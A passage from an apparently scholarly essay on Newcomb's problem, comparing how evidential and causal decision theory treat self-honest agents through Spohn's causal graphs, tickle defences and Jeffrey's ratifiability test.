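At an accuracy of 0.99 this is $979,000 for an agent that is certain to act on its conclusions, $980,000 for one that considers its conclusions no guide to its acts, and $981,000 for one that is certain to do the opposite. The evidential rule therefore favours concluding "one box" however little the agent trusts itself, because the conclusion is now direct evidence about the box. The causal gain is still −1,000(q1 − q2), provided the predictor filled the box before the agent started thinking. So the claim that neither theory favours a conclusion unless the agent trusts itself holds for predictors that track acts, but only for the causal theory when the predictor tracks conclusions.

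If the predictor reads conclusions, an agent with access that has concluded "one box" no longer has an evidential reason to act on that conclusion. The agent is 99% confident that the box is full, whichever act it performs next. Taking one box has an evidential value of $990,000 and taking both has a value of $991,000, so evidential and causal decision theory both favour taking two boxes.

Neal constructs a case of this kind using agents who randomize. Half have settled on taking one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but can't foresee the result of each agent's random draw. It predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, so it is right 80% of the time both for agents who take one box and for agents who take two. But an agent who knows that she has settled on 0.8 can infer that the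 predictor expected her to take one box and that the million is therefore there, so her act no longer gives her any evidence about the box.

Some models rule out a mismatch between an agent's conclusion and its act by definition. Sjölander, for example, defines evidential and causal agents as agents that perform the act their theory recommends.

### A true verdict and a usable one

A causal decision theorist can object that none of this affects the original verdict. The question in Newcomb's problem is which *act* is better, and the dominance argument answers it without any premise about the agent's beliefs about its own reasoning. *Timeless Decision Theory* states the dominance principle with only one proviso, that the choice cannot causally affect the state of affairs in question, and that holds here. Taking both boxes leaves Tess $1,000 better off than taking one would, however little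 she trusts herself, and the same is true of someone who has never formed a view about her own future acts.

An evidential decision theorist can make a similar reply. The values of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both are conditional on acts and do not depend on q1 or q2. An agent in the third row of the table is indifferent between the two conclusions but still regards taking one box as much better news than taking both.

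This objection is correct about the truth of the verdicts. A verdict on acts can be true of an agent that has no idea what it will do. "You would be better off going to bed at ten" can be true of someone whose resolutions have no effect on when he goes to bed, but the advice is useless to him if all he can do is make another resolution. An agent that acts by way of its conclusions is in the same position if q1 equals q2. It can correctly accept that taking both boxes is better, yet the causal rule gives it no reason to conclude "both" instead of "one box". The postulate lets this kind of agent use the verdict.

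An agent might also act without predicting its act. It could see that both boxes together contain more and take them without ever thinking "I will take both". It can then use the causal verdict as it stands, without the postulate. So whether a verdict needs the postulate depends on how the agent gets from reasoning to action. The postulate matters for an agent that forecasts its own act and then acts on the forecast, which is how many formal models represent deliberation. Some arguments for one-boxing involve the stronger claim that an agent's choice has to cohere with its beliefs about itself, in which case the verdict on acts would also depend on those beliefs.

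The causal theorist can make this reply more safely than the evidential theorist. Dominance holds whether the predictor predicts acts or conclusions, as long as the box's contents are already fixed. The evidential verdict on acts holds only if the act is still evidence about the contents once the agent has accounted for everything else it knows, including its own conclusion. Neal's randomizing agents show that this condition can fail even when the predictor's record looks equally good for one-boxers and two-boxers.

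### Whether the missing premise is about probability

A different diagnosis is that the standard statement of the problem leaves out how the prediction and the choice are related. David Wolpert and Gregory Benford, a physicist who had worked with Newcomb, argue for this view. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, describe two reasoners, Fearful and Realist. Each tries to maximize expected payoff, but they factor the joint probability of the choice y and the prediction g in different ways:

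- Fearful: P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)
- Realist: P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g)

Fearful thinks the predictor's algorithm fixes how likely each prediction is given each choice, so she can set only the probabilities of her choices. She does best by making one-boxing certain. Realist thinks he can set the probabilities of his choices independently of what the predictor has done, so he does best by making two-boxing certain.

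Wolpert and Benford prove that the two assumptions are incompatible except when the choice is certain. In one of their examples, Realist takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the prediction. But if the predictor is perfect, he must always take both boxes after a two-box prediction and never after a one-box prediction. No joint distribution satisfies both requirements. In a longer version of *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, they try three ways of merging the games. Two lead to contradictions, and the third is Realist's game again.

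They conclude that Newcomb's question is not properly posed until someone specifies which game the agent is playing. After that, it has a single correct answer, and dominance no longer conflicts with maximizing expected payoff. On their analysis, it doesn't matter whether the predictor is perfect or just good, or even whether it makes its "prediction" before the choice. It could observe the choice afterwards through an unreliable sensor, and Realist would then be like someone who believes he can hide his choice from the predictor completely. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) explains the disagreement similarly, but in terms of what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. One-boxers assume that the predictor would have foreseen the different choice, while two-boxers hold the prediction fixed.

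The evidential calculation needs the predictor to be accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers separately, which Neal regards as the natural reading of "the predictor is right 99% of the time." The philosopher Isaac Levi instead read the phrase as describing the predictor's overall record. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts two-boxing achieves that record without any skill. The opaque box is then always empty, so taking one box is no evidence that it contains a million.

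Neal objects to Wolpert and Benford that Realist's reading leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. Two-boxers claim only that the choice does not *cause* the prediction, so they don't need to assume that the two are statistically independent.

A single joint distribution is enough to show this. Suppose the agent is evenly divided about its act and the predictor is 99% accurate:

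| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| A=1 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| A=2 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

An evidential theorist conditions on the act, using one row of the table at a time. Given A=1, the credence that the box is full is 0.495 divided by 0.5, or 0.99, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $979,000. A causal theorist adds up the first column, uses the resulting credence of 0.5 that the box is full for both acts, and finds that two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $1,000. Both theorists accept the same four probabilities but disagree about which of them to use. Neal's objection therefore seems right, and specifying the joint distribution does not settle which act is rational.

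Even if Wolpert and Benford were right, the premise they say is missing would not replace self-honesty. In the evidential formula, the choice between their two games affects only the term in square brackets. In Fearful's game that term is 1,000,000(2p − 1) − 1,000. In Realist's game it is −1,000, because the box is equally likely to be full after either act. The formula multiplies either term by (q1 − q2), so the product is still zero for an agent that considers its conclusions no guide to its acts. This case does not arise in Wolpert and Benford's analysis because their players set the probabilities of their choices directly, with no step between concluding and acting that could fail.

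## The view that a self-honest agent takes one box

An agent that trusts its conclusions should conclude "one box" under the evidential rule and "both" under the causal rule, so trust alone doesn't favour either answer. Several arguments nevertheless start from an agent's beliefs about its own decision and conclude that the agent takes only one box, and not all of them rely on evidential decision theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but he came to find the two-boxers' usual complaint, that the game rewards irrationality, "self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theory itself recommends taking one box.

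### A decision that comes before the prediction

Spohn represents decision problems as causal graphs. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends causally on the first. The ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem has three nodes: the act A (which Spohn labels B), the prediction P and the payout M. The payout depends on both the act and the prediction, so arrows run from A to M and from P to M. There is no arrow between A and P, so an agent who relies on this graph treats the prediction as independent of the act and takes both boxes.

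Adding an arrow from A to P would mean that taking one box causes the prediction that fills the opaque box, and one-boxing would clearly be best. But the prediction comes before the act, so the arrow seems to require backward causation, which Spohn rejects as absurd. He argues that the arrow can be correct if it stands for something else.

To explain what it stands for, he adds a node for the agent's decision, A*. This node covers the whole "decision situation", meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention to take one box or both. Spohn calls a graph with such a node *reflexive*, because it includes the agent's deciding as well as what the agent is deciding about. He compares four graphs:

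| Graph | Arrows | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A → M, P → M | Take both |
| Ordinary, with an added arrow | A → P, A → M, P → M | Take one |
| Reflexive, with a hidden cause X | X → A*, X → P, A* → A, A → M, P → M | Take both |
| Reflexive, with the decision as the cause | A* → A, A* → P, A → M, P → M | Take one |

The graph with X comes from the philosopher Ellery Eells, who wanted to explain why the act and the prediction match so often. Neither causes the other, so he inferred that they have a common cause, X. In his graph, X can affect the act only through the decision, and an agent that already knows its decision learns nothing more about the box from its act. Eells concluded that the agent should take both boxes.

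Spohn's suggestion is that the decision is itself the common cause. In his graph, events happen in this order:

- **A\*:** The agent decides to take one box.
- **P:** The predictor detects the decision and predicts one-boxing, so the opaque box gets the million.
- **A:** The decision also leads the agent to take only the opaque box when the time comes.
- **M:** The agent receives $1,000,000.

Every arrow runs forward in time, and the decision helps to cause the prediction, so a causal decision theorist can count the million among the decision's effects. If the predictor reads decisions with 99% accuracy and the agent always acts on them, deciding on one box has a causal value of $990,000 and deciding on both has a causal value of $11,000. The evidential rule assigns the same figures to the two acts, but here they measure what each decision causes. The earlier result that concluding "one box"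 costs a causal agent up to $1,000 depended on the assumption that the predictor had filled the box before the agent began to think. Without that assumption, deciding on one box is worth $979,000 more than deciding on both.

Spohn uses two stories about smoking to show that he has not simply become an evidential theorist. In the familiar story, which works like Nozick's medical case, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Spohn agrees with other causal theorists that someone with the desire should smoke. In his own version, the desire itself causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. He says that someone who knows this should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He therefore counts a correlation between an act and something else only when the agent's own decision produces the correlation.

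### How the decision drops out of the graph

Two conditions in Spohn's model together serve as a self-honesty postulate. First, when the agent decides, it has a credence of 1 that it is in its actual decision situation. This is close to access, although it also covers the beliefs and desires behind the conclusion. Second, the agent gives no credence to performing an act that would be irrational in a given decision situation, since it expects to remain rational. If only one act is rational, this amounts to trust with no margin for doubt.

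Self-knowledge alone does not lead to one-boxing. Eells had already accepted the same condition, and his agent takes both boxes. Spohn's agent instead takes one box because Spohn's graph has an arrow from the decision to the prediction.

The agent still has to compare its options, which is difficult if it is already certain of its decision. Spohn therefore derives an ordinary graph from the reflexive one by removing A*. (He had earlier argued that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts, and the ordinary graph respects that rule.) Removing the node takes two operations:

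1. *Reduction* deletes A* and adds arrows to preserve the connections that ran through it. If the deleted node was a common cause of two others, the usual rule adds an arrow from the earlier of the two to the later.
2. *Truncation* deletes every arrow that ends at an act, because a deliberating agent treats its act as something that it sets itself.

The prediction precedes the act, so the usual rule for reduction would add the arrow P → A. Truncation would then delete that arrow, leaving the three-node graph in which the agent should take both boxes. Spohn changes the rule so that the new arrow always runs from the act to the decision's other effect, even if that effect came first. The arrow A → P therefore survives truncation, and the agent takes one box. Spohn calls this arrow a "shadow arrow" because it is what remains of the common cause after A* is removed.

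Spohn defends the change on grounds of consistency. If a decision had a side effect that came after the act, the usual rule would keep the arrow to it, and he thinks timing should not matter. But a causal theorist could be equally consistent by deleting the arrow in both cases. In the story where the desire to smoke causes cancer, smoking does no damage whether the cancer starts before or after the first cigarette, so an arrow from smoking to cancer would treat an effect of the desire as an effect of the act. Spohn's verdict depends on treating it that way, and the argument from timing doesn't show that he should.

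### Whether the agent still has a choice

Spohn finds his view more convincing in the toxin puzzle. In his version, a person has until midnight to form the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her sick for a few hours. If a brain scanner detects the intention, she gets $10,000 whether or not she drinks. By noon the result of the scan will be settled, so she will have no reason to drink. If she foresees this, it is hard to see how she could intend to drink.

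Spohn replies that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so someone who expects to think again at noon has not decided. A person who wants the money should therefore make up her mind before midnight and drink at noon without reconsidering.

A player in Newcomb's problem might not hear about the game until she is standing in front of the boxes, which seems too late for an early decision. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals the commitment. He compares this to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. He admits that such a commitment "sounds strange" and may be the weak part of his account.

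The comparison shows that people can have settled attitudes they have never thought about, but not that a rational person's settled attitude would favour one-boxing. A lifelong causal theorist who examined her own attitudes might discover that she had always been committed to taking both boxes. Advice to have decided differently would come too late to affect the prediction.

The toxin puzzle can also support two-boxing. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, takes the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem to show that someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it. Schwarz similarly distinguishes choosing from binding oneself. Binding turns a person's later self into an automaton that carries out the plan, so the later self makes no decision when facing the boxes.

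The same distinction applies to Spohn's early decision. If the player can still choose when she reaches the table, taking the extra $1,000 costs her nothing, because her early decision has already affected what is in the box. If she can't, there is no choice left to evaluate. Refusing to reconsider would help her keep a profitable resolution, but it gives her no reason to leave the money if she does reconsider.

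### Coherence between the prediction and the choice

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) keep Spohn's common cause but replace his early decision with a process that lasts from the predictor's interview to the player's choice. They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit together, and that her choices fit with them. The player's psychological make-up at the interview therefore influences both the prediction and her eventual choice. On this account, she need not have decided by the interview, and she may change her mind several times afterwards.

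They compare the process to a golf swing. A golfer's follow-through can't affect the ball's flight, because the ball has already left the club. An injured golfer might therefore decide to spare her shoulder by swinging hard and stopping as soon as she has hit the ball. But she would keep hitting bad shots, because a swing that is going to stop early differs from a good one before it reaches the ball. Similarly, a player who is going to take both boxes will already differ from a one-boxer when the predictor interviews her.

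This leads them to reject what two-boxers usually take for granted, that someone who took one box and won $1,000,000 would have won $1,001,000 by taking both. In that claim, the act changes but the past stays fixed. In a *backtracking* counterfactual, earlier events also change to fit, as in "If she had caught the six o'clock train, she would have set an alarm the night before." Viger and colleagues think the counterfactual about the boxes should backtrack too. If the winner had taken both boxes, she would have been a different sort of person at the interview, the predictor would have noticed, and she would have left with $1,000.

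The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, held that counterfactuals normally keep the past fixed. To imagine a different act, we imagine a tiny miracle just before it. Viger and colleagues respond with a dilemma:

- If the miracle doesn't change the prediction, the predictor is wrong, despite her stipulated reliability.
- If it does change the prediction, the opaque box is empty, as they claim.

Lewis could accept that the prediction would be wrong. A predictor who is right 99% of the time sometimes makes mistakes, and one imagined mistake doesn't change her record. Viger and colleagues add that the predictor's success is no accident and so should carry over to imagined cases. But a reliable link between people's characters and their choices lets us infer what would happen if the player had a different character, not what would happen if the player acted *out of* character, as Lewis's miracle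 requires.

They also consider a player who tries to exploit her own honesty. She convinces herself that she will take one box, infers that the predictor was convinced too, and then takes both. Until the last moment she has access and trust, but she is wrong about what she will do. Viger and colleagues reply that a person who is going to switch gives signs of it, so the predictor will usually have left the box empty. Coherence therefore requires her to take one box as well as believe that she will. In another respect it requires less than self-honesty, because she need not know how her own states lead to her choice, only believe that they do and that the predictor has read them correctly.

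Viger and colleagues agree that if the player falls ill just before the show and a friend takes her place, the friend should take both boxes. The prediction was about somebody else, so it has no connection with the friend's choice. By the dominance argument, both women should take both boxes, and Viger and colleagues take this as a sign that the argument misses something. A causal theorist can grant that the original player could have learned a lot about the opaque box from her own choice, while the friend can learn nothing from hers. But whichever woman plays, the visible box adds $1,000 to whatever the opaque box contains.

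The main objection is that coherence with a past prediction gives the player no reason to leave $1,000 behind. According to Schwarz's post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, an agent should do as well as it can in its present situation. It directly controls only its present choice and should treat its own future acts like those of another agent. The player has even less control over the interview, which is already over. In Newcomb's problem she also cares only about money. If acting in character were worth more than $1,000 to her, she should take one box even under causal decision theory, but the payoffs would no longer be those of Newcomb's problem.

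Viger and colleagues would reply that coherence is a condition of being rational, rather than something the player happens to want. But then coherence doesn't determine which choice she should make. The philosophy student in their game-show story thinks like a two-boxer at the interview, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Her choice fits her character as well as a one-boxer's does. To criticize her, Viger and colleagues need the further premise that the rational course is whatever reliably makes the most money, and causal theorists already reject that premise.

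Viger and colleagues try to make the premise more appealing with another game. A player can take $1,000,000 from one box and leave, or first open a second box that holds $1,000. Opening the second box has a 99% chance of triggering a trapdoor that drops the million out of reach. They expect that few two-boxers would open the second box, and they think Newcomb's problem resembles this game. But in this game, opening the second box *causes* an expected loss of $990,000, so causal decision theory also recommends leaving it shut.

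Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early causal decision theorists, proposed a harder case for one-boxers, in which the player may look inside the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Viger and colleagues object that this scenario is incoherent, because the player could become a "defier" who takes the thousand only if she sees the million, and the predictor can never be right about a defier. That seems too strong, because the predictor can keep a good record as long as there are few defiers. Viger and colleagues allow for this in a footnote and still recommend leaving the thousand, though they wonder whether anyone would do it. Schwarz reports that many of his one-boxing students also favored leaving the thousand when both boxes were transparent. Evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes in that case, because the player can already see what they contain.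 These students were relying on the value of being committed to one-boxing rather than on what their choice would show.

### What a committed two-boxer could be aiming for

A two-boxer can be coherent, then, but she might still be unable to justify her choice. Noonan (2015) argues in *Two-boxing is irrational* that this difficulty arises once an agent believes it will take both boxes. Noonan calls an agent "committed" to an act if it believes it will perform the act because it has decided to, but has not yet done so. For an agent whose decisions are its conclusions, this is the strict reading of self-honesty. Noonan builds the postulate into the description of the two-boxer.

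The argument relies on a principle about aims that can only be described by saying what *would* happen in other circumstances. Noonan imagines a businessman who is obsessed with outdoing his rival. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million through honest hard work, or $3 million dishonestly. He wants to do better than the rival would have done in his place, and he believes the rival would have made $1 million. This gives him a plain aim, to make more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal but does not favour either of the others. According to Noonan's principle, an aim about what would have happened can justify an act only by producing a plain aim that the act achieves.

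Noonan then applies the principle to a committed two-boxer, who believes that the opaque box is empty:

1. He wants to get more than he would if he took one box. Since he thinks that box is empty, this gives him the plain aim of getting more than nothing.
2. He can't deny that he will get more than nothing if he takes one box, because all the evidence about the predictor indicates that one-boxers get a million.
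3. The plain aim therefore doesn't favour taking both boxes, and by the principle, the original aim cannot justify the choice without it.
4. He has no other justification, so taking both boxes is irrational.

A committed one-boxer has the plain aim of getting a million, and he does not expect to achieve it if he takes both.

An agent can consistently think that the opaque box is empty and that he will find a million in it if he takes only that box. If he is 99% sure that he will take both boxes and the predictor is 99% accurate, his credence that the opaque box is full is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. His credence that it is full *conditional* on taking one box is still 0.99. Noonan notes that if the agent becomes certain of taking both, this conditional credence becomes undefined rather than falling.

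A causal theorist will object to the second step, because what the two-boxer would expect if he learned that he was taking one box differs from what taking one box would get him. He is 98% sure that it would get him nothing. Suppose he looks inside the opaque box and sees that it is empty. Only taking both boxes can then achieve the aim of getting more than nothing, so Noonan's principle allows it. Yet looking only raised his confidence that the box was empty from 98% to 100%, and he could not change its contents anyway. Noonan can reply that the conditional credence also changed, from 0.99 to zero. But letting that credence decide which act is justified amounts to applying the evidential rule, which the causal theorist disputes.

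Noonan acknowledges that a two-boxer can avoid the argument's conclusion by rejecting the principle about aims. The two-boxer would then have to say that he only wants to get more than he *would* by one-boxing, even though he can't name any plain aim that two-boxing achieves and one-boxing does not. That may be less strange than Noonan suggests, because if the contents of one box are already fixed, all a choice between the boxes can achieve is to get him $1,000 more than he otherwise would.

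The claim that there is no other justification is also doubtful. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* rejects the dominance principle behind the standard case for two-boxing, but defends two-boxing with a different principle that connects rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

Even if every step is sound, the numbered argument applies directly only to agents who believe they will take both boxes. Tess has concluded "both" but gives herself only an even chance of doing it, so she is not committed in Noonan's sense. Neither is someone who reaches for both boxes without forming a view about what he will do. To show that two-boxing is irrational for everyone, Noonan must either apply the principle about aims to these agents separately or assume that a rational agent can't act without first believing that it will.

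### Predictions that make themselves true

Noonan's two-boxer makes a decision and then forms a belief about what he will do. Some accounts treat the decision and the belief as the same thing, or nearly so. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, observes that philosophers have mostly studied the "unhappy cases" in which the two differ. A familiar example is Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. Hieronymi considers the "happy cases", in which a person predicts that she will do what she has strong reason to do.

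*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a forum post about agents that reason about themselves, goes further, arguing that if an agent models its own thinking well enough, predicting its act involves the same reasoning as deciding on it. The prediction can then help bring about the act. The post gives the example of self-confidence, where someone who believes she can improve works at it and becomes competent, while someone who believes she can't doesn't try.

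A prediction is a *fixed point* if an agent that makes it goes on to do what it predicted. Whether a prediction about Newcomb's problem is a fixed point depends on how the agent responds to its own predictions:

| Type of agent | After predicting "one box" | After predicting "both" | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does whatever it predicts | Takes one | Takes both | "One box" and "both" |
| Always takes both | Takes both | Takes both | "Both" |
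| Always takes one | Takes one | Takes one | "One box" |
| Does the opposite | Takes both | Takes one | None |

For an agent that does whatever it predicts, "I will take one box" and "I will take both" are each self-fulfilling. Suppose two such agents face the predictor, and one predicts that it will take one box while the other predicts that it will take both. Each agent knows what it has concluded, believes it and acts on it, so both are self-honest on the strict and calibrated readings. Neither is mistaken about itself, but with a 99% accurate predictor the one-boxer can expect $990,000 and the two-boxer $11,000.

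Honesty therefore doesn't determine which prediction the agent should make. The agent also needs a way to rank the fixed points, and the post suggests that its real decision is to choose the most effective one. If "most effective" means having the highest expected payoff, the agent should predict "one box" and take one. But ranking the fixed points by the payoff the agent expects at each one repeats the evidential calculation.

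A causal theorist would rank the predictions by the effects of adopting them. If the box is already full or empty when the agent chooses a prediction, the agent's credence that it is full must be the same for both options. Predicting "both" and acting on it is then worth $1,000 more. The ranking favours "one box" only if the agent adopts its prediction early enough to influence the predictor, and that brings back Spohn's problem of the early decision.

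The post also claims that akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, should not occur in an agent that predicts itself well enough. A commenter replies that someone can know exactly what he will do and still wish he would do something else. That seems right. Professor Procrastinate's prediction may be honest and accurate, but it isn't a decision to leave the review unwritten. Predicting himself better would make him more certain that he will fail, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the failure.

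Jessica Taylor's *subjective implication decision theory* offers a way to compare options without predicting which one the agent will choose. The agent believes that it runs on a particular computer, so that whatever it selects, the computer does. It works out what its beliefs imply about the reward for each option, and picks the option with the highest reward. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it believes that the opaque box is full if and only if it will take that box alone. This has two implications:

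- If I take one box, I will get $1,000,000.
- If I take both boxes, I will get $1,000.

Taylor's agent takes one box because it supposes that "I" choose differently and accepts whatever follows, including a different prediction. Under causal decision theory, an agent instead imagines a change in what its own computer does and holds fixed everything the computer can't affect, including the prediction. Taylor's agent also cooperates with an exact copy of itself, by the same reasoning. If it gets 10 points when the copy cooperates and 1 point when it defects itself, then, because the copy will do the same as it does, it expects 10 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

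The agent's belief that its computer does whatever the agent selects plays the role of trust. The agent doesn't need access, because it compares the options before concluding what it will do. It therefore doesn't have to choose between self-fulfilling predictions, though a version of this problem returns for programs that can prove what they will do before they act.

A causal theorist can accept both implications and still take both boxes, since neither shows that taking one box causes the million to be there. The implications fail when the predictor is only 99% accurate, because some one-boxers get nothing. The agent would have to replace "if I take one box, I will get $1,000,000" with the probability of getting $1,000,000 given that it takes one box. If it then chose the option with the higher average reward, it would be following the evidential rule.

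## The view that a self-honest agent takes both boxes

The evidential rule favours one-boxing because taking one box is evidence that the opaque box is full. But an agent that has honestly observed its own leanings may already know as much about itself as the predictor did, and then taking one box gives it no further evidence. Ellery Eells, whose common-cause graph Spohn set out to revise, used this argument to defend evidential decision theory. He accepted that two-boxing is rational and argued that the evidential rule also recommends it once the agent knows its own leanings.

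### An inclination that the predictor has already read

Philosophers call this the "tickle" defence, after an example in which an agent feels a tickle in his left little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Once he has checked for the tickle, he knows what the box contains, and his choice gives him no further evidence about it. Real players have no such tickle, but Eells thought a sophisticated player always has a "metatickle", which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. As Huttegger reconstructs the argument, the common cause in Eells's graph can influence a rational agent only through those beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her act gives her no further evidence about the box.

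Let T be the inclination that an agent observes in itself, with T=1 for leaning towards one box and T=2 for leaning towards both. T comes earlier than D, since an agent can lean one way before its reasoning has concluded anything. T *screens off* the act from the box if, for every a and t,

Cr(full | A=a, T=t) = Cr(full | T=t)

An agent that knows T would then keep the same credence about the box whichever act it learned it was going to perform.

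Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), illustrates screening off in *Decision* by adding numbers to the story of the smoking gene, which goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. A smoker with the bad form of the gene has a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. With the good form, the chances are 50% and 1%. A smoker who thinks it 30% likely that she has the bad form should put her risk of cancer at 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits, so quitting is better news. But once she learns which form she has, her risk is 20% for the bad form or 1% for the good form, whether or not she quits. Under the evidential rule, she should then go on smoking if she enjoys it.

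In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor reads T with 99% accuracy and has no other information. Before the agent has looked inward, it thinks either inclination equally likely and expects to act on whichever it has 95% of the time. Its evidential values are then as follows:

| What the agent has noticed | Cr(full), given one box | Cr(full), given both | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
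| Nothing yet | 0.941 | 0.059 | $941,000 | $60,000 |
| It leans towards one box | 0.99 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| It leans towards both | 0.01 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Until the agent notices its inclination, one-boxing is worth $881,000 more than two-boxing. Once it notices, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whichever inclination it finds. This result requires the agent to have access to the inclinations that precede its conclusions, as well as to the conclusions themselves. It requires hardly any trust, since an agent that notices a pull towards one box and has no idea whether it will follow that pull gets the same values as one that is 95% sure it will.

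In this example, an evidential agent that notices a leaning towards one box will take both. A predictor that reads only inclinations would therefore detect the leaning but predict the wrong choice. To predict self-observing agents reliably, it would have to foresee what they do after observing themselves.

### When the act still carries news

Suppose the predictor does foresee this and forecasts the final act with 99% accuracy, whatever the agent's inclination was. Then Cr(full | A=1, T=t) is 0.99 and Cr(full | A=2, T=t) is 0.01 for both values of t. T no longer screens off the act, and the evidential values return to $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

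The defence can also fail because the predictor relies on something that the agent can't observe, and very little has to stay hidden. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, derives the point at which an evidential agent is indifferent. With the standard payoffs it is

Cr(full | A=1) − Cr(full | A=2) = 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

If the difference is any larger, the agent should take one box. Suppose an agent has noticed that it leans towards one box, but the predictor has noticed a slight restlessness that the agent missed. The agent's credence that the box is full is 0.991 if it takes one box and 0.985 if it takes both. Self-observation has removed more than 99% of the original difference of 0.98, but one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, $991,000 compared with $986,000.

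In a passage that Huttegger quotes, David Lewis granted that Newcomb's problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, at least if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence them, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of two theories, and that an agent needs a good deal of insight to apply either. A causal theorist, for example, has to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. This justifies the comparison, but Lewis's partly rational agent still has an evidential reason to take one box.

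Lewis's concession also limits what the tickle defence can establish. An agent that knows it leans towards one box isn't facing Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it, because it expects the prediction to be right if it takes one box and wrong if it takes both. By that definition, the defence shows that a self-honest evidential agent faces a different problem with the same boxes and payoffs, not that it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

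Even perfect screening off leads to two-boxing only because two-boxing dominates. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes a case without a dominant act. A cinema-goer would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal signal on the screen when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only if the signal moves him to. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, so the evidential rule initially favours going. As he deliberates, he becomes more confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the time his act gives him no further evidence, he is nearly certain of finding some. The evidential rule now favours going because his deliberation has led him to believe falsely that there is popcorn, although the sensible course was to stay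 in his seat.

### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

Eells's agent has to observe its own mind. Jeffrey proposed a test that an agent can apply by supposition alone, so less sophisticated agents could also use it. An option is *ratifiable* if it is still at least as good as every alternative when the agent supposes that it has finally decided on that option. Jeffrey's motto, which Sobel quotes, was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen".

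For this purpose the agent's conclusion D has to be a decision and not just a forecast. With V for evidential value, deciding on a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

V(A=a | D=a) ≥ V(A=b | D=a)

Suppose that the predictor reads decisions with 99% accuracy, and that any slip between decision and act is an accident it can't foresee. The test then gives these values:

| Supposed decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Ratifiable? |
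|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 | No |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 | Yes |

An agent that supposes it has decided on one box would rather take both, so one-boxing fails. Two-boxing passes.

To apply the test, the agent must estimate what the opaque box contains if it decides on one box and takes both anyway. That credence is a ratio:

Cr(full | A=2, D=1) = Cr(full and A=2 and D=1) / Cr(A=2 and D=1)

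Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to make either decision and expects to slip one time in a hundred. The denominator is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, the numerator is 0.99 times that, and the ratio is 0.99. If the agent expects to slip only one time in a million, both numbers shrink and the ratio is still 0.99. But if it is certain that it will do what it decides, the ratio is zero divided by zero. The test therefore needs the small margin for doubt that the definition of trust allows. An agent that always follows through can still use the test, as long as it isn't completely certain that it will follow through.

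Jeffrey's examples of slips include a stroke that prevents the agent from carrying out a decision, and a secret dose of sodium pentothal that makes a prisoner confess after he has decided not to. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, because the test assumes that the decision is final.

The verdict depends on whether the predictor can foresee these accidents. If it forecasts the act with 99% accuracy, slips included, then taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, whichever option the agent supposes it has decided on. So one-boxing is ratifiable and two-boxing is not. The ratifiability test fails in the same way in van Fraassen's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the same influences make both prisoners slip. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* identifies the gap in the reasoning: an agent's self-knowledge can screen off the box's contents from its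 choices, but screening them off from its acts requires a further assumption about how choices fail.

The predictor's record might not show which kind of predictor it is. If an agent slips once in a hundred times, a predictor that reads decisions perfectly but cannot foresee slips will be right about 99% of the agent's acts. A predictor that foresees slips but makes random errors one time in a hundred will have the same record. Ratifiability favours two-boxing with the first predictor and one-boxing with the second.

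Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's version is plausible, since nobody would expect two prisoners to have strokes at the same moment. This doubt is weaker in Newcomb's problem, where a good enough brain scan might reveal both a decision and an approaching stroke. In any case, Jeffrey gave up the claim that the ratifiability test solves all such problems. According to Sobel, he still believed it in 1981 but had changed his mind by 1983, when he was finishing the second edition of his book. Jeffrey writes in *Decision* that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases".

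### Ratifiability without slips

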